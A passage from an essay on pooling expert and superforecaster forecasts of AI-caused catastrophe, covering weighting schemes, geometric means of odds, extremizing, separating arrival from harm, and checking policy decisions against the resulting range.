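A correlation among individuals also need not hold between groups. Doctors who read more journals may make better diagnoses, but a hospital whose doctors read more can still have worse results than another if it lacks a scanner. Superforecasters may owe part of any short-run lead to frequent updating, which doesn't help forecasts last updated in October 2022, and AI experts may know things that only matter later. The true long-run gap is *r* × *d* plus the effect of all other differences between the panels, and we don't know whether that effect favours the experts or the superforecasters.

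If the panels' errors are independent and neither panel tends to forecast too high or too low, the best weights are proportional to 1 divided by the square of each panel's typical error. A panel whose typical error is 10% smaller than the other's should then get a weight of 55%, and one whose typical error is half the other's should get 80%.

Giving either panel 80% therefore means claiming that its errors about 2100 are half as large as the other's. No track record supports that, so a range from 20% to 80% is already wider than the evidence justifies. The panels' errors are also probably correlated, because the participants read the same arguments for months. If both panels are wrong in the same direction, no choice of weights will correct the error.

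### Separating arrival from harm

A forecast of catastrophe from AI combines a forecast that powerful AI will arrive with a forecast of what it will do. Ignoring the small risk from weaker systems,

chance of catastrophe = chance of arrival × chance of catastrophe given arrival.

The 2023 collaboration includes both camps' median probabilities for the arrival of advanced AI and for catastrophe. Dividing each camp's catastrophe median by its arrival median gives a rough probability of catastrophe if advanced AI arrives.

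| By 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI arrives | 90% | 88% | 0.98 |
| Existential catastrophe | 0.12% | 20% | 167 |
| Catastrophe, given arrival | 0.13% | 23% | 170 |

The sceptics' forecast of catastrophe would stay at about 0.12% if they adopted the concerned camp's figure for arrival, but would rise to about 20% if they adopted its figure for harm. Nearly all the disagreement is therefore about harm, and neither camp has a record of scored forecasts on that question.

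Some of the disagreement may still be about timing, since Rosenberg and colleagues found that the sceptics expected AI to displace humans as the main force in the world about four centuries later than the concerned camp did. Asking forecasters separately for the chance that this happens by 2100 would be useful.

The XPT's follow-up survey allows a second check. When participants supposed that AI able to replace human labour arrived by 2070, the ratio between the panels' extinction forecasts fell from about nine to six. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked them to suppose instead that AI had made world output grow by more than 15% in a single year. The superforecasters' median was again 1%, but the AI experts' was 3%, half their median under the first supposition. Perhaps some experts took fast growth as a sign that people had kept AI under control, as several participants did in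 2023. Only 23 experts answered, so the difference could also be chance. In any case, how much of the gap comes from disagreement about harm depends on how the question defines AI's arrival.

Evidence about a group's accuracy should change its weight only on the questions that evidence concerns. The experts forecast four AI results better than the superforecasters did, which favoured the experts by very roughly 8 to 1. That is a reason to give them more weight on how fast AI improves, but little reason to give them more weight on whether it will kill people. By 2026 the two groups gave almost the same dates for AGI, so their weights now hardly affect the combined forecast of when it will arrive. For forecasts of harm, equal weights are a reasonable starting point, with a range of 20% to 80% for each group's weight.

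### Choosing a pooling rule

The simplest rule is a weighted average. If the experts' probability is *a*, the superforecasters' is *b*, and the experts' weight is *w*, the pooled probability is

*wa* + (1 − *w*)*b*.

The main alternative works with odds. If *A* and *B* are the two panels' odds, the pooled odds are

*A*^*w* × *B*^(1 − *w*).

With equal weights, the combined odds are the geometric mean of the two groups' odds. For extinction from AI, the experts' 3% converts to odds of 0.0309 and the superforecasters' 0.38% to odds of 0.0038. The square root of their product is 0.0109, which is a probability of 1.1%.

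| Experts' weight | Average of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| 80% | 2.5% | 2.0% |

The weights matter more here than the rule for combining the forecasts. Moving the experts' weight from 20% to 80% more than triples the geometric mean, while switching rules changes the answer by at most a factor of 1.6.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another, and has no idea which to trust. If exactly one of the experts is right, the ordinary average of 5.5% is the correct answer, because the probability is equally likely to be 10% or 1%. The geometric mean of odds, which gives 3.2%, makes more sense when both numbers are rough estimates of the same thing. That probably describes the XPT's panels better.

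If a discovery leads everyone to triple their odds, the geometric mean also gives the same result whether the panels update before pooling or someone updates the pooled forecast. An ordinary average lacks this property, which statisticians call external Bayesianity.

When forecasts are pooled by the geometric mean of their odds, one extremely low forecast can overwhelm the rest. In the 2023 collaboration, Riley gave a 30% chance of catastrophe and Claire gave one in a billion. Their forecasts average 15%, but the geometric mean of their odds gives 0.002%. A single forecast of zero makes the pool zero, and some XPT superforecasters answered zero. It's therefore safer to take each panel's median and pool the medians.

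A median doesn't show how far apart a panel's forecasts are. The sceptics' final mean in 2023 was 0.46%, almost four times their median. Someone who is calculating expected deaths and thinks each member is equally likely to be right should use the mean.

### What the research on pooling can settle

In 2014 Ville Satopää and colleagues compared several rules for combining forecasts on 69 geopolitical questions, with about 1,300 forecasters. The geometric mean of odds had better Brier scores than the average or the median. A comparison on 847 resolved Metaculus questions had a similar result. The table gives Brier scores, so lower is better.

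| Rule | All forecasts weighted equally | More weight on recent forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | 0.138 | 0.122 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 |

Giving recent forecasts more weight improved each score by 0.013 to 0.016, about twice the difference between the best and worst pooling rules. The age of a forecast may deserve more attention than the pooling rule, and the XPT's forecasts are now four years old.

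These tests can't show which rule is better for forecasting extinction. The two rules give 1.7% and 1.1% at equal weights, and it would take about 480 independent non-events in a row to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1. The rules also perform about equally well when everyone's probabilities are moderate, as David Seaver found in 1978 using trivia questions on which individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

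Weighting people by performance is harder still, because nobody has a track record on this question. FRI's nearest substitute is intersubjective accuracy, which measures how well people predict other participants' answers. Among the top fifth of each panel on this measure, the median forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for experts. Pooling those figures at equal weights gives about 0.15%, a seventh of the result for the full panels. Limiting the panels to their top fifth changes the pooled forecast more than moving one group's weight from 20% to 80% does.

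It's a weak basis for a weight, though, because the expert figure comes from five people. The Forecasting Research Institute also notes that superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, whom many of them may have known from earlier tournaments. The 0.15% is worth reporting as a check on the main result but shouldn't replace it.

### Why extremizing fails here

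Extremizing means pushing a pooled forecast further from 50%, usually by raising the pooled odds to a power above 1. It corrects for forecasters holding different pieces of evidence. Suppose an event starts with an even chance, and two people each have a separate piece of evidence that justifies 70%. Someone with both pieces should say about 84%, because odds of 7 to 3 multiplied by themselves are 49 to 9. The geometric mean of the two people's odds is still 7 to 3, and squaring those odds gives the right answer.

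An extremized pool did best in Satopää's test. On the Metaculus questions, however, extremizing by raising the odds to the power 2.5 hardly changed the Brier score and worsened the logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily.

Applying the same power to the XPT's 1.1% would reduce it to about one in 80,000, far below what either panel believes. The participants had also spent months sharing their evidence, so there was less reason to extremize.

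In 2021 the computer scientists Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden gave a theoretical case for a milder factor of up to about 1.73. They push the forecast away from what people would have believed before seeing any evidence, and that starting point need not be 50%. A factor of 1.73 lowers the pooled forecast from 1.1% to 0.04% if the starting point is 50%, but raises it to about 6% if the starting point is 0.1%. Since the panels disagree about the starting point for extinction from AI, it's better not to extremize at all.

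### Why nobody should pool the 2023 camps

In 2023, the two camps' final medians were 20% and 0.12%. With equal weights, their average is 10%, and the geometric mean of their odds gives 1.7%. Neither is a meaningful estimate of the risk, because FRI chose the size of each camp and how far apart the camps would be.

The median member of the imaginary population described earlier gives a 1% chance of catastrophe. If an organiser divides the population at 1%, the medians of the two groups average 2.4%. Inviting only people below 1% and above 10% raises that average to 11%, and inviting only those below 0.1% and above 25% raises it to 21%, although the population's forecasts are the same in each case. The geometric mean of the two medians also depends on the cut-offs, but it varies less, from about 1% to 2.4%.

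The XPT's medians can at least serve as rough evidence, because FRI didn't assign people to those panels based on their answers. The 2023 figures are better used as two separate scenarios for testing a decision.

### Pooling the parts separately

In the follow-up survey, superforecasters put the chance of extinction given arrival at 1%, and AI experts put it at 6%. Averaging the two with equal weights, using the geometric mean of odds, gives 2.5%. Multiplying that by a 60% chance of arrival, the rough figure from the 2026 survey answers, gives about a 1.5% chance of extinction. Varying the experts' weight in the first step from 20% to 80% gives a range from 0.9% to 2.5%.

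This result is somewhat higher than the range from pooling the overall forecasts, mainly because it uses newer views on when AI will arrive. The 60% is probably too high, and at 40% the central figure would be 1.0%. Because the inputs are so rough, it makes sense to report both this result and the simpler pool instead of choosing whichever looks better.

### Reporting more than one number

A fair summary for extinction from AI by 2100 would be "about 1%, with a range from 0.6% to 2%". It should explain that these figures pool the XPT's October 2022 medians using the geometric mean of odds, with the experts' weight running from 20% to 80%. It should also say that the central estimate uses equal weights because the panels tied on the resolved questions and have no record on harm. It should include the original medians, 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for experts, so that readers can apply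 their own weights. The range covers only the choice of weights, and the true uncertainty is much wider.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes also asking how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. The answers give three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (*C*), certainty that it won't (*N*), and ignorance (*I*). "Belief" is *C*, and "Plausibility" is 1 − *N*, the share that the evidence doesn't rule out.

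Lohn's example is a six-sided die with only three visible faces, one with a star and two blank. The Belief in rolling a star is 1/6, because only one face is known to have a star. The Plausibility is 4/6, because the three hidden faces might all have stars too. Someone going only by the visible faces would give a probability of 1/3.

Lohn converts the three numbers into a probability with *C*/(*C* + *N*), and shows that the camps of 2023 could have had the same evidence *for* catastrophe despite their starting medians of 0.1% and 25%:

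| | *C* | *N* | *I* | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 50% |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% | nearly 100% |

These numbers are invented, and FRI didn't ask the camps for anything like them. If they were the camps' real views, the two sides would disagree only about how strong the case *against* catastrophe is. Lohn thinks it more likely that the concerned participants had a high *C* and the sceptics a high *N*.

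The two questions are worth asking because a 1% forecast based on strong evidence of safety calls for a different response from a 1% forecast based on almost no evidence. Paying for research may be better than acting on the second forecast, while there may be little left to learn about the first.

The arithmetic for combining people's answers is much less convincing. Lohn takes two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If they represent certainty that no catastrophe will happen, it is 3% or 4%, depending on the formula. Lohn acknowledges that the methods can give strange and varied results. So it's better to report the strength of evidence for each panel separately.

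### Checking the decision

The next step is to find the probability at which a decision would change, and see whether it lies inside the range. If a government will pay up to $1 million to save a life anywhere in the world, a safety measure that costs $10 billion has to save at least 10,000 lives on average. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so a 0.38% risk means about 30 million expected deaths, and the measure has to remove at least 0.033% of that risk. If the risk is 3%, it has to remove only 0.004%.

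The choice of panel matters only if the measure's effect lies between those two figures. A measure that would remove a hundredth of the risk, for example, passes with either panel. A government that counted only its own citizens, say 4% of the world's population, would need an effect 25 times as large. The measure's effect may be harder to estimate than the risk.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* also objects that officials can't tell from a 20% forecast whether anything they do would change it, and recommends asking for forecasts under different policies. FRI did a little of this in 2023. The median sceptic would lower their forecast from 0.1% to 0.09% if governments enforced an international pause in AI research for at least six months, and to 0.05% if yearly corporate investment in AI fell to a quarter of its 2021 level. These forecasts are closer to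 what a government needs than the 0.1% alone, though they don't estimate what a pause would cause, because a world with a pause would probably differ in other ways too.

Sometimes the panels' disagreement doesn't matter. In surveys before and after the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked superforecasters and experts how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among different existential risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share each time. When FRI asked how to divide $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on such risks, the superforecasters put nuclear war first and AI second in the survey after the tournament. A funder with a small budget could therefore favour AI without choosing between the panels. Similarly, one of the 2023 sceptics thought that a 1% and a 25% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policy,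 since both were "too damn high".

Clancy studied a decision that does depend on which panel's forecasts are used. With the XPT experts' forecasts of biological risk, faster science does more harm than good if the long-run future is worth more than roughly 100 to 500 years of humanity's present welfare. With the superforecasters' forecasts, the threshold is 20,000 to 100,000 years. Many people would value the future somewhere between these two thresholds.

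Clancy gave the superforecasters a 3 in 4 chance of being right. If the threshold is inversely proportional to the risk, taking the arithmetic mean of the panels' yearly risks with those weights gives a threshold of about 400 to 2,000 years. A geometric mean gives about 4,000 to 20,000 years. The arithmetic mean suits Clancy's view better, because he treated one panel as right and the other as wrong. The choice of mean changes the answer tenfold here, so it's important to make that choice before seeing the result.

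Clancy multiplied the 25% chance that the experts were right by a 50% chance that the danger still depended on new discoveries and a 50% chance that faster science couldn't also end the danger sooner. This gave about a 6% chance that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk. He acknowledged that the loss in those cases could still outweigh the gains in the rest, and advised funding both faster science and protection against its dangers. When a decision changes within the range, it is often better to look for an option that is acceptable at both ends than to refine the weights.

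It also helps to decide in advance what would prompt a review. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests reassessing plans that assume slow progress once AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own or carry out more than half of AI research. A good time to revisit the weights themselves is when FRI scores the XPT questions that resolve in 2030.

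### Common errors

| Error | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Taking a short-run record at full strength | One panel gets a weight above 80%, and the only reason given is its tournament results |
| Using the same evidence twice | The AI benchmark results raise both the chance of arrival and the experts' weight on harm |
| Pooling groups recruited by view | The answer changes when the organiser's cut-offs change |
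| Mixing different questions | Someone averages a forecast of extinction with one that also covers permanent loss of control |
| Extremizing a rare event | The pool is lower than every panel's own forecast |
| Including zeros in a geometric mean | The pool is exactly zero |
| Choosing the rule after seeing the answer | The write-up gives one rule and one set of weights, with no alternatives |
| Treating the range of weights as a confidence interval | The write-up calls 0.6% to 2% the range that probably contains the true risk |
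| Reporting too many digits | The result is "1.07%", although changing the weights can double it or halve it |
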